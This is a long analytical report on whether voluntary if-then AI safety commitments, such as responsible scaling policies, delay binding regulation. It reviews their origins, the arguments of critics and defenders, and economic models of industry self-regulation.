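# The charge that if-then AI safety commitments help developers postpone binding regulation

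## If-then commitments and the debate over them

In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous capability that a future artificial intelligence (AI) model might have and the safeguards such a model would need, and promises to hold the model back if those safeguards are not ready. Since 2023 the leading frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have published policies built around such commitments, and several governments have encouraged them. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether these promises lead towards binding law or take its place.

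### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described them in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. He gives their general form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with developers delaying release or development if they need time to put the mitigations in place. He works through one example at length, a model that could coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

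A model crosses the threshold, or tripwire, if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. Few people have the knowledge to make such weapons, and fewer still want to. The worry is that a widely available model could give expert advice to anyone who asked.

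If a model crosses the threshold, the developer may release it only in a way that reliably prevents even determined users from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Neither requirement was easy to meet in 2024, when users could still get around models' restrictions with the right patterns of dialogue. A developer that cannot meet both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

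It is hard to test whether a model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The ideal experiment would compare the success rates of novices with and without the model, but nobody can run it because it would end with people making weapons. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but those studies are slow and expensive. Most developers in 2024 used a much simpler test and asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A low score is reassuring, because a model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to manage the harder task. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the model may have memorised similar material. Even a low score can mislead if the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the model's best performance.

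Developers leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the tripwire. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, committed in its first policy to test at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. They applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. So companies will sometimes act on the "then", at least when it requires extra safeguards rather than a halt, which is a much bigger commitment.

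### Where the idea came from

The first version of if-then commitments was called a "responsible scaling policy", or RSP. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, worked on the idea with several parties during 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. METR also wanted a good policy to state how the developer would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments.

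Anthropic published its own RSP on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic put off defining level 4. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, highlighted the company's promise to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety standard.

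OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had four risk levels, from low to critical. The company assigned these levels both before and after it applied safeguards. It could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below.

Google DeepMind published its version on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Critical Capability Levels and tests meant to give warning before a model reached one. The framework was looser than the other two. Karnofsky pointed out that the company had not yet assigned specific safeguards to each level and would decide on them case by case.

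Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks if they had not already done so. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also reports that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Companies use many names for these documents, and this report calls them all "safety frameworks".

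### What the designers wanted

METR and Karnofsky both hoped the commitments would serve as a prototype for regulation. In 2023 nobody had much experience of testing models for catastrophic capabilities or of deciding how much protection was enough. Companies could try out methods faster than a legislature could, others could criticise the results, and regulators would later have working methods and people who knew how to use them. METR did not expect regulators to just copy the companies' standards, since outsiders would probably want stricter ones.

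Supporters of if-then commitments also wanted them to help companies plan. A company that expects its models to reach a tripwire in a few years, and has promised not to proceed without certain safeguards, has a reason to start building those safeguards now. Anthropic reported that several of its teams, including security, had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. Anthropic hoped that if every leading developer made similar promises, competition would turn into a "race to the top", because developers would have to solve the safety problems before moving on to the next model.

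If-then commitments also had political appeal. People in 2023 disagreed sharply about whether catastrophic AI risk was close, distant or imaginary, and an if-then commitment lets them agree on a policy without settling the question. As Karnofsky explains it, someone who expects the dangerous capability soon can expect serious safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in the distant future or never can expect to do little beyond running tests.

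The conditional design of if-then commitments is clever, and it also partly explains the suspicion that followed. A company that privately thinks the triggering condition is far off gives up almost nothing by making the promise and gains goodwill immediately.

Neither METR nor Karnofsky presented voluntary promises as sufficient. METR wrote that it expected them to be inadequate and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It revised that paragraph on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good replacement for regulation or an immediate pause.

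Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed in 2023 that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He nonetheless writes in his paper that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that in the end "AI developers should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves."

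He did allow early commitments to contain an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. METR had proposed wording that would require a company using the clause to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

Karnofsky also offered an example timetable. More companies would publish commitments over the first one or two years, perhaps joined by governments and civil society groups, while companies that already had commitments learned what was practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would start to matter after that. Once the practices had matured, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could write regulations based on commitments that had proved workable. That would be roughly the second half of 2026, by which time the European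 Union and California had laws that drew on the frameworks. Until the practices matured, he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, though they could give companies incentives to develop their own.

So the plan did involve waiting. Whether that counts as sensible sequencing or delay depends a good deal on what happens when the wait ends, and on what the companies do when a legislature tries to end it.

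### Promises, laws and waiting for evidence

The term "if-then" describes the form of a rule but doesn't specify who enforces it. A developer that adopts such a rule voluntarily sets the threshold, runs or commissions the test, judges the result and can later rewrite the entire rule. Outside pressure can still influence developers. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do, so a safety practice that spreads through an industry can become part of the legal standard of care. He also thinks the prospect of public anger and government action gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, provided that somebody is monitoring them.

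A law can take the same conditional form, with a public authority choosing and enforcing the threshold. Lawmakers have often used training computation as a stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under the EU AI Act, regulators presume a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

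Proponents of a separate, evidence-first position think that costly binding rules should wait until evidence of the risk meets a high standard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this view. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should go beyond existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers want to pursue highly committal policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard.

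In its bare form, this position commits nobody to anything, because it doesn't require anyone to name the finding that would be enough or what should happen once it arrives. An if-then commitment specifies both. The two sometimes overlap. Bommasani and colleagues also asked for a blueprint of policy responses to different societal conditions, which would look a lot like a set of if-then rules if anyone wrote it in enough detail. Casper and colleagues found that request and the three milestones beside it easy to agree with and "unworkably vague".

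Not everyone who asks for evidence-based policy wants to wait for harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with observed injuries, so a legislature could act before anyone gets hurt.

### The charge and the people who make it

Critics charge that frontier developers, and governments friendly to them, favour conditional and evidence-first arrangements because these delay binding law. The critics add that, during the delay, the companies continue to decide what counts as dangerous.

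Casper and colleagues, computer scientists at MIT and the Canadian institute Mila, argue that demands for more evidence served to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels and could do the same for AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarises related work that compares AI firms with those industries because of how they fund academic research and concentrate control over data and computing power. The comparison fits the evidence-first position more readily than it fits safety frameworks, because a promise to stop at a named point differs from a demand for more proof. Anyone extending the history to safety frameworks has to show that the two work in the same way.

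Other scholars focus on companies' control over their own commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability, partly because companies revise them unilaterally, but also credits the laboratories with investing more in safety than any law required. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can justify the pace of its releases while claiming to be about as careful as its competitors.

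Some of the distrust comes from people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. Those who want an immediate pause fear that a conditional one will replace it. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited Anthropic with helping to spread if-then commitments but called its presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

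Many of those who reject the charge agree with the critics that binding law is needed. They include the people who designed the frameworks and policy researchers who see promises as an early stage of regulation. *RSPs are pauses done right* called good policies basically necessary as a first step and complained that pause advocates had no coherent policy to put in their place. Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit of 2025, compared AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before federal regulators turned them into rules. But he cautioned that aviation had decades to do this and AI may not, and that companies could use their promises for "safety washing". In a statement the UK Government published when the sixteen companies signed at Seoul, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the step and said that other regulatory measures would obviously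 have to accompany it.

Investors and officials who take the evidence-first position reject the charge because they think postponing binding law is the right policy while the evidence is thin.

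## What the charge claims, premise by premise

The charge has four premises, and its critics differ on which one they reject. Investors who want binding law to wait can accept the first three and reject the fourth, while designers of the safety frameworks are more likely to reject the second.

1. Frontier developers gain when binding rules arrive later or demand less.
2. If-then commitments and evidence-first arguments make binding rules arrive later or demand less.
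3. In the meantime, developers decide which capabilities count as dangerous and whether their models have them.
4. The public ends up worse off than under the law it would otherwise have had.

Premise 1 is close to a truism about any rule that costs money, although a company can gain from a strict rule that its rivals find harder to meet. Critics usually mean something stronger, the motive claim that developers favour conditional commitments *because* of the delay. Premise 2 is the effect claim, and premise 3 is the control claim. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a developer can intend a delay that never happens, cause one it never wanted, or keep control of its thresholds while a legislature goes ahead with binding regulation anyway.

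### Motive

In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c 2023), by Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, predicted that developers would "push hard for the misleading version" of these policies, one that seemed to cover the risks without measuring them. They would argue that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation or help rivals abroad. Campos thought policymakers would probably accept this version because it offered them both safety and rapid progress. The physicist Max Tegmark thought "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of "the same lobbying firm that coined 'clean coal,'" in a remark quoted in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil 2023), a paper from the campaign group Control AI.

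Neither remark is evidence of what anyone at a developer intended. Internal messages showing that executives adopted a framework to head off a bill would be evidence, as would a pattern of making promises when a bill advanced and dropping them once it failed. The claim would be much weaker if a developer backed a law that held it to its own promises while that law had a real chance of passing.

The denials come mostly from the people who designed the policies. Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea, agreed with METR in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. But a company can adopt someone else's sincere idea for its own reasons. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, allows for this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which defends the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. He imagines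 a developer that "just made the commitment to look good" and expects it to abandon the promise when keeping it would clearly constrain the developer.

Some recent behaviour does not fit the motive claim well. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a 2026 letter whose signatories included engineers and executives close to frontier AI development. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested an agency modelled on the American aviation regulator that could halt a dangerous release. Suggesting an agency commits a company to little until there is a bill to support or oppose, so the companies' lobbying records are a better test of their motives.

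### Effect

Testing the effect claim requires working out what law would have passed without the commitments. After the 2026 revision, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, put a strong version of the claim to Anthropic's staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they were, and had used them to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider harder rules. Karnofsky agrees at least that the policies appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation looked roughly at their best.

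Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he, like METR, saw the commitments as a way to bring if-then rules closer to law. He accepted that they had failed at this, and blamed changing political will, limited uptake by other developers and the difficulty of specifying precise thresholds years ahead. He also conceded that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have, but reasonably asked how that had worsened the prospects for regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh needs an example of a minister or legislator who held back a rule because of a company's promise to support the claim.

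Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued with Campos over the same issue in 2023. Hubinger thought that enacting the policies in law would make better regulation easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic impact would keep creating new chances to legislate. Campos thought there would be too little time to correct a weak first law. In a 2026 comment on Karnofsky's post, Hubinger wrote that the case for the policies had always depended heavily on turning them into regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen". This is a large concession, but the policies could have failed to produce regulation without preventing it.

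Karnofsky is less pessimistic, pointing out that a requirement to have something like an RSP is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or nearly passed. He doesn't think any of that regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He says that in the current political climate, it is much easier for a law to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. If he is right, voluntary promises partly determine what later laws contain, so a retreat like Anthropic's could also weaken those laws.

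Sometimes there may have been no law for voluntary commitments to delay. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House a set of voluntary safety commitments. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, saw in them the same reassurances that companies had offered when the internet and social media were new. The linguist Emily Bender complained in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the agreement lacked enforcement and that "This is not regulation." But she also guessed that the White House had turned to voluntary promises because a split Congress left it few other options, in which case the promises displaced very little.

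Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the developers' policies as freedom to scale "without limits or guardrails" and credits the group's 2023 campaign with keeping an endorsement of them out of the Bletchley communiqué. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT by their estimate, outside a single international project. No such ban followed. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the commitments delay regulation, because developers made the Seoul commitments six months later, leaving little time to see what governments would do without them.

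### The argument about diverted effort

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, makes a claim about the commitments' effect that doesn't depend on companies having misled any legislator. He says that around 2023, people worried about AI catastrophe could have told policymakers that progress was already too fast and pressed for measures to slow it immediately, but they put most of their money and talent into conditional commitments instead. In his account, testing organisations such as METR and Apollo would supply the "if", and people inside companies and governments would draft the "then".

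He thinks neither part has happened. He says nobody has worked out how to connect a capability test to government action, and the few companies that tried anything like an if-then commitment regretted it. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote. He wants advocates to work on measures that take effect at once, such as liability for AI harms or limits on building data centres, and to tell politicians directly about the risk of extinction. He overstates his case when he says that no company signed on, since sixteen signed at Seoul and Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out the danger.

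Other commenters disputed how much effort the plan had absorbed, though all their figures were guesses from memory. Habryka put it at around 60 percent of talent and funding. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, answered that only two or three of its current staff had come from full-time technical jobs in AI safety. When another commenter named fourteen METR people with long histories in the field, including Barnes, Barnes explained why most of them did not count as technical hires. Habryka replied that he cared more about losing people who could campaign or start organisations. He had also supposed that Anthropic's policy directed most of the company's safety work, but he cut his estimate to 15 or 20 percent of the work at Anthropic after Karnofsky told him this was not "remotely right".

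Karnofsky mainly replied that the direct route had no better prospects. He had seen almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs or deliberately slowing AI, which he thought was worse news for campaigners who wanted an immediate pause than for supporters of RSPs. He argued that testing for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to the results had at least changed what companies did, and he saw significant elements of the approach in California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Habryka countered that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had come closest to success because it would have created direct liability without depending on capability tests. (The bill would also have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, much as the frameworks do.) A commenter who had campaigned for a conditional treaty thought there was no appetite for either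 approach.

Habryka makes a good case that the conditional plan took up scarce people's time and delivered less than its supporters hoped. The effect claim also requires that the same people would have won a binding law by asking for one directly, and his case for that is weaker.

### Control and harm

The control claim is the easiest to check, because the frameworks are public. Miotti and Wasil object that the frameworks reverse the usual burden of proof. Companies in other high-risk industries must show that their plans are safe, but a company with a responsible scaling policy (RSP) can continue until tests show that a model is dangerous. The company also decides when to use its escape clause, which Campos calls the "white knight clause", and he points out that no developer thinks of itself as the bad guy.

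Campos also complains that the thresholds don't include probabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy described a level 3 model as "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by itself. He asks whether that means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether an "unlikely" event happened because the company managed the risk badly or because it was unlucky.

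Miotti and Wasil objected that RSPs did not require a company to specify whether it would pause. This was unfair to Anthropic at the time, because its policy did specify this, in bold type. Later events gave more support to their worry about enforcement, since Anthropic removed its promise to pause by rewriting the policy.

Civil-society critics made a similar point about the White House commitments, which were not if-then promises. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded." Amba Kak is executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. In the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, she describes the problems on the companies' list as "comfortable to business as usual" and names competition and discriminatory effects among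 those missing. A company that chooses the conditions that trigger its own if-then commitments can likewise leave out dangers it would find expensive to fix.

Control matters most if it biases the company's judgement. Karnofsky says that as Anthropic prepared for its higher thresholds, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to pause alone. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, and he later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives. A developer could answer the control claim by giving an outside body the authority to set the threshold or overrule the result, but publishing more of its own reasoning would not be enough.

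The critics agree much more about control than about harm. Miotti and Wasil fear extinction, and argue that waiting for a danger to appear is self-defeating if nobody would survive it. Bender thinks talk of self-replicating models "doesn't sound like grounded thinking about actual risks". A law that satisfied one side might seem useless to the other, so premise 4 depends on which law the promises displaced. Karnofsky denies the premise for the most drastic option, a global pause. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have prevented years of useful safety research and removed almost no catastrophic risk, compared with a pause at the point the original policy implied. Habryka replied that he would have wanted an early pause mainly because it would have made later ones more likely.

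### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose a company sincerely wants regulation and publishes an if-then commitment to show how regulation could work. A legislative committee approves of the commitment and shelves its own bill until the company has tried it out. In this case the effect claim is true even though the motive claim is false. If Thomas's account of Anthropic's intentions is accurate, the same could be true of Anthropic.

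A company that wants only to delay regulation might argue that a rule based on training computation would catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and that legislators should wait for better tests. The company may still be right, because its motive doesn't affect how well training computation predicts danger.

Finally, if a retired professor with no money in AI made the same proposal in the same words, the argument would be no better or worse, and legislators who followed the advice would delay the law just as long. Habryka's complaint is largely about people like this, who worked at nonprofits and did not expect to profit from delay.

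Interest alone therefore doesn't refute a claim, but it matters when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Anyone can examine an argument about training computation, but few outsiders can check a developer's report that its model is below a threshold. In an invented example, a developer whose model is below the threshold reports this 95 times in 100. If a candid developer whose model is above it would wrongly make the same report 5 times in 100, the report multiplies the odds that the model is below by 19. If commercial pressure raises the rate of wrong reports to 60 in 100, the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. A listener who started at even odds should then be 95 percent confident that the model is below the threshold after the candid developer's report, and 61 percent confident after the pressured developer's.

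One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people had written so much about it without mentioning his financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage. That interest does little to rebut his argument that precise thresholds are hard to set years ahead, which others can assess for themselves, but it is a good reason to want outside confirmation that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls. His admission of pressure is harder to weigh, because people usually give extra credit to testimony that embarrasses the speaker's employer, but this testimony also supported the change he was defending.

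### The opposite charge

Other critics accuse the same companies of wanting too much regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle gave this suspicion its usual name, "bootleggers and Baptists", in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023. He cast people sincerely worried about AI risk as the Baptists, and large developers as the bootleggers, because they can afford licences and compliance departments that start-ups and open-source projects can't. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he has an interest as well.

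*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls for binding oversight of the most capable models, with licensing as one option, which is the kind of proposal this charge is aimed at. At least one of its 24 authors worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. That connection is a reason to look closely at who could afford a licence, but it isn't evidence about whether licensing would make the models safer.

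Both charges start from who gains from a policy, and both need separate evidence that the policy has the effect its critics fear. Critics making either charge also worry that a few companies will write the rules for everyone. Kak holds something like both views. At the 2023 summit she praised the promises to test AI before release, but warned, in AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

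Both charges can be true of the same company if they concern different rules. A large developer might resist liability or an enforceable pause, which would be very expensive, but welcome a licence it can easily afford. It might even prefer a law based on its own framework, because that would spare it stricter rules and require smaller rivals to produce similar paperwork. The charges contradict each other if they mean that the same rule would leave the company both better and worse off overall.

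A company's position on the details of a bill can help show whether it wants protection from rivals or delay. A company seeking protection should favour high fixed costs and few exemptions for small developers, while one seeking delay should oppose enforceable duties even when they fall only on the largest firms. A critic who counts opposition to a bill as proof of stalling and support for it as proof of self-protection is no longer testing the claim about motive, because either position would count as bad faith.

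## How voluntary promises can keep a law from passing

A company that expects a costly law can sometimes make it less likely by voluntarily doing something cheaper. Economists have modelled this since the late 1990s, mostly with polluters in mind. Their models show how voluntary commitments could help AI developers postpone binding regulation, and why a promise that stops a law doesn't always leave the public worse off.

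### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a bill would cost an AI developer 100 and has a 60 percent chance of passing, so the developer's expected cost is 60. If the developer publishes a safety framework that costs 10 and reassures enough legislators to cut the bill's chance to 30 percent, its expected cost falls by 20 to 40, with a certain 10 for the framework and an expected 30 for the law.

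Suppose also that the law would be worth 200 to the public, and that the framework would be worth 50 if the law failed and would add nothing if it passed. Without the framework, the public can expect 0.6 × 200 = 120. With it, the public can expect 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 95. The public loses 25, even though the framework makes AI safer and the developer keeps every promise in it. The public would break even if the framework were worth about 86 when the law failed.

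A framework acts as a substitute for a law when it makes the law less likely to pass. It could also act as a template and make the law more likely to pass, by showing legislators a rule that companies can follow. If the bill's chance rises to 70 percent, the public can expect 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155.

| | Chance of the law | Developer's expected cost | Public's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
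| No framework | 60% | 60 | 120 |
| Framework as substitute | 30% | 40 | 95 |
| Framework as template | 70% | 80 | 155 |

Publishing a template raises the developer's expected cost from 60 to 80, so a developer that foresaw this and cared only about money would not publish one. It might still do so if it wanted the law for other reasons, or if it expected the resulting law to cost it less than the one it would otherwise face.

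### Why campaigners and officials let a law drop

The example assumes the fall from 60 to 30 percent. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains such a fall by the cost of political campaigning. In its model, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of entering politics. The idea comes from studies of how established businesses keep rivals out of their markets, usually by making entry less profitable. A company facing a possible law can instead make consumers well off enough that a campaign is no longer worth the cost.

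Suppose a law is worth 200 to the public but has no chance of passing without a public campaign, which costs 100 and gives it a 60 percent chance. The public campaigns, because the expected benefit is 120, which is 20 more than the cost. If a voluntary framework worth 50 is already in place, the law would add only 150, and a 60 percent chance of that is worth 90, which is less than the campaign costs. The public therefore doesn't campaign and gets no law, but it is better off with 50 from the framework than with the expected 20 from campaigning without one.

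Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, concluded in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation* magazine, 2003) that voluntary action by a whole industry, such as the chemical makers' Responsible Care programme, was unlikely to harm the public. If the industry does too little, activists can still use the money and energy they saved to press for a law.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, reach a similar result for a public agency that has to persuade a legislature. The agency gathers evidence and argues its case, and each extra percentage point of probability costs it more effort than the last. It stops when another point costs as much as the point is worth. In the numbers above, a point is worth 2 when there is no framework (1 percent of 200) and 1.5 when there is one (1 percent of 150), so the agency stops sooner. In their notation,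 the agency chooses the probability *p* at which

γ′(*p*) = *U*(*q*\*) − *U*(*r*),

where γ(*p*) is the cost of the effort, *U*(*q*\*) is public welfare under the law and *U*(*r*) is public welfare under the company's voluntary measures. Better voluntary measures shrink the right-hand side, and the law's chance falls with it.

The public still gains in this version, provided the agency acts in the public's interest and judges the framework correctly. With the framework in place, the agency could have kept the bill's chance at 60 percent, giving the public an expected 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. If it lets the chance fall to 30 percent and accepts 95, the effort it saves must be worth at least 45. The public's expected benefits fall by 25, from 120 to 95, but it saves at least 45 in effort, so it is at least 20 better off.

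The public loses overall, then, only if something goes wrong that this simple model leaves out. Legislators may overrate the framework. A legislator who thinks it is worth 150 will see little point in fighting for a law worth 200. Legislators may also wrongly expect the framework to last. If the developer abandons it as soon as the bill fails, the public can expect only 0.3 × 200 = 60, half of what it could expect without any promise. Or officials may save themselves work by dropping the bill, leaving the public worse off.

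Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment raised the first two worries. Lyon's reassurance also depends on activists being able to start again later. That assumption is reasonable for many kinds of pollution, but less so for AI if, as Campos thinks, there will be too little time to correct a weak start.

### When the government negotiates

Governments often bargain with companies before they try to legislate. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator and a polluter who negotiate over how much pollution the company will cut, knowing that a legislature may impose a law if the talks fail. When there is only one company, it and the regulator can always find an agreement that benefits both. The company agrees to do more when the law is more likely. In the running example, the developer would accept any agreement that cost it less than 60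 if the law had a 60 percent chance of passing, but would accept a cost of no more than 30 if the chance were 30 percent. A strong enough threat can produce the best possible level of protection, though Segerson and Miceli don't find that it always will.

This gives companies a reason to volunteer early. Fleckinger and Glachant add the negotiation to their model. The company first takes voluntary measures, the agency then seeks an agreement, and legislation follows only if they fail to agree. The voluntary measures weaken the agency's threat before the talks begin. In the running example, the most the developer would agree to bear falls from 60 to 40, including the 10 it has already spent. Whenever a company volunteers in this version, the public ends up worse off because the agreement is weaker.

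The company does this only when it faces a tough negotiator. If the agency is weak, the company will get most of what it wants from the talks anyway, so it has no reason to spend money beforehand. Fleckinger and Glachant find that the public may then do better if the agency cannot make agreements and must go straight to the legislature. Their results hold when they let the company lobby against the law. But if the agency can influence only how strict the law is, and not whether it passes, voluntary measures leave public welfare unchanged.

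Safety frameworks fit the first stage of this model fairly well. The Seoul commitments look more like the second stage, since companies made them at a summit of governments. In the model, though, the agency gives up further regulation in return for the agreement. Governments at Seoul did not promise to do that, so the model applies to AI only to the extent that they acted as if they had.

Critics of the frameworks often complain about delay, but these models don't capture it well because in them the law either passes or fails once. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, follow a company, activists and a regulator over time, and find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. When there is no regulator, that possibility helps activists, because a boycott might force the company to act. When there is a regulator,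 it hurts activists, and the company volunteers to head off public regulation. Delay can harm the public even if the law is certain to pass. If the law in the example provides its benefit of 200 evenly over ten years, and the framework provides its 50 the same way, the public loses 15 for each year of waiting.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A developer can usually break or rewrite its framework without legal penalty, as polluters can with most voluntary agreements. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, finds that such agreements can still serve the public better than legislation when industry lobbying of the legislature is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator heavily discounts future costs and benefits. The first condition makes sense if lobbyists would have severely weakened the law. The second matters because a company that cares about future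 costs has more reason to keep its promise if breaking it would lead to a law. AI developers racing to release the next model may care too much about the next few months for the threat of a later law to restrain them.

An industry can also enforce its own agreement. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, model companies that pay an independent enforcer to monitor and punish them. If the government enforces the agreement instead, a pollution tax is always at least as efficient. With an independent enforcer, the agreement can be more efficient than the tax, but only if the enforcer can monitor companies much better than the government can, or punish them more heavily. An AI developer that judges its own compliance meets neither condition.

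Companies may also stay out of a voluntary agreement and let others bear the cost. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. McEvoy and Stranlund point out that an industry can sometimes reach its target anyway, because members can cut more to make up for the companies that stay out. This works for pollutants whose harm depends on total emissions, but not for a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, because extra caution at five developers can't cancel out a dangerous release by a sixth. The pollution models therefore understate the advantage of a law that covers all six developers over a partial agreement.

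### Experiments with voters, activists and officials

The models assume that people want less regulation once companies have volunteered to regulate themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that can demand environmental rules. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports that the experiments covered six environmental issues, and calls the work a notable exception in a literature that had rarely asked whether companies' own rules change what voters want.

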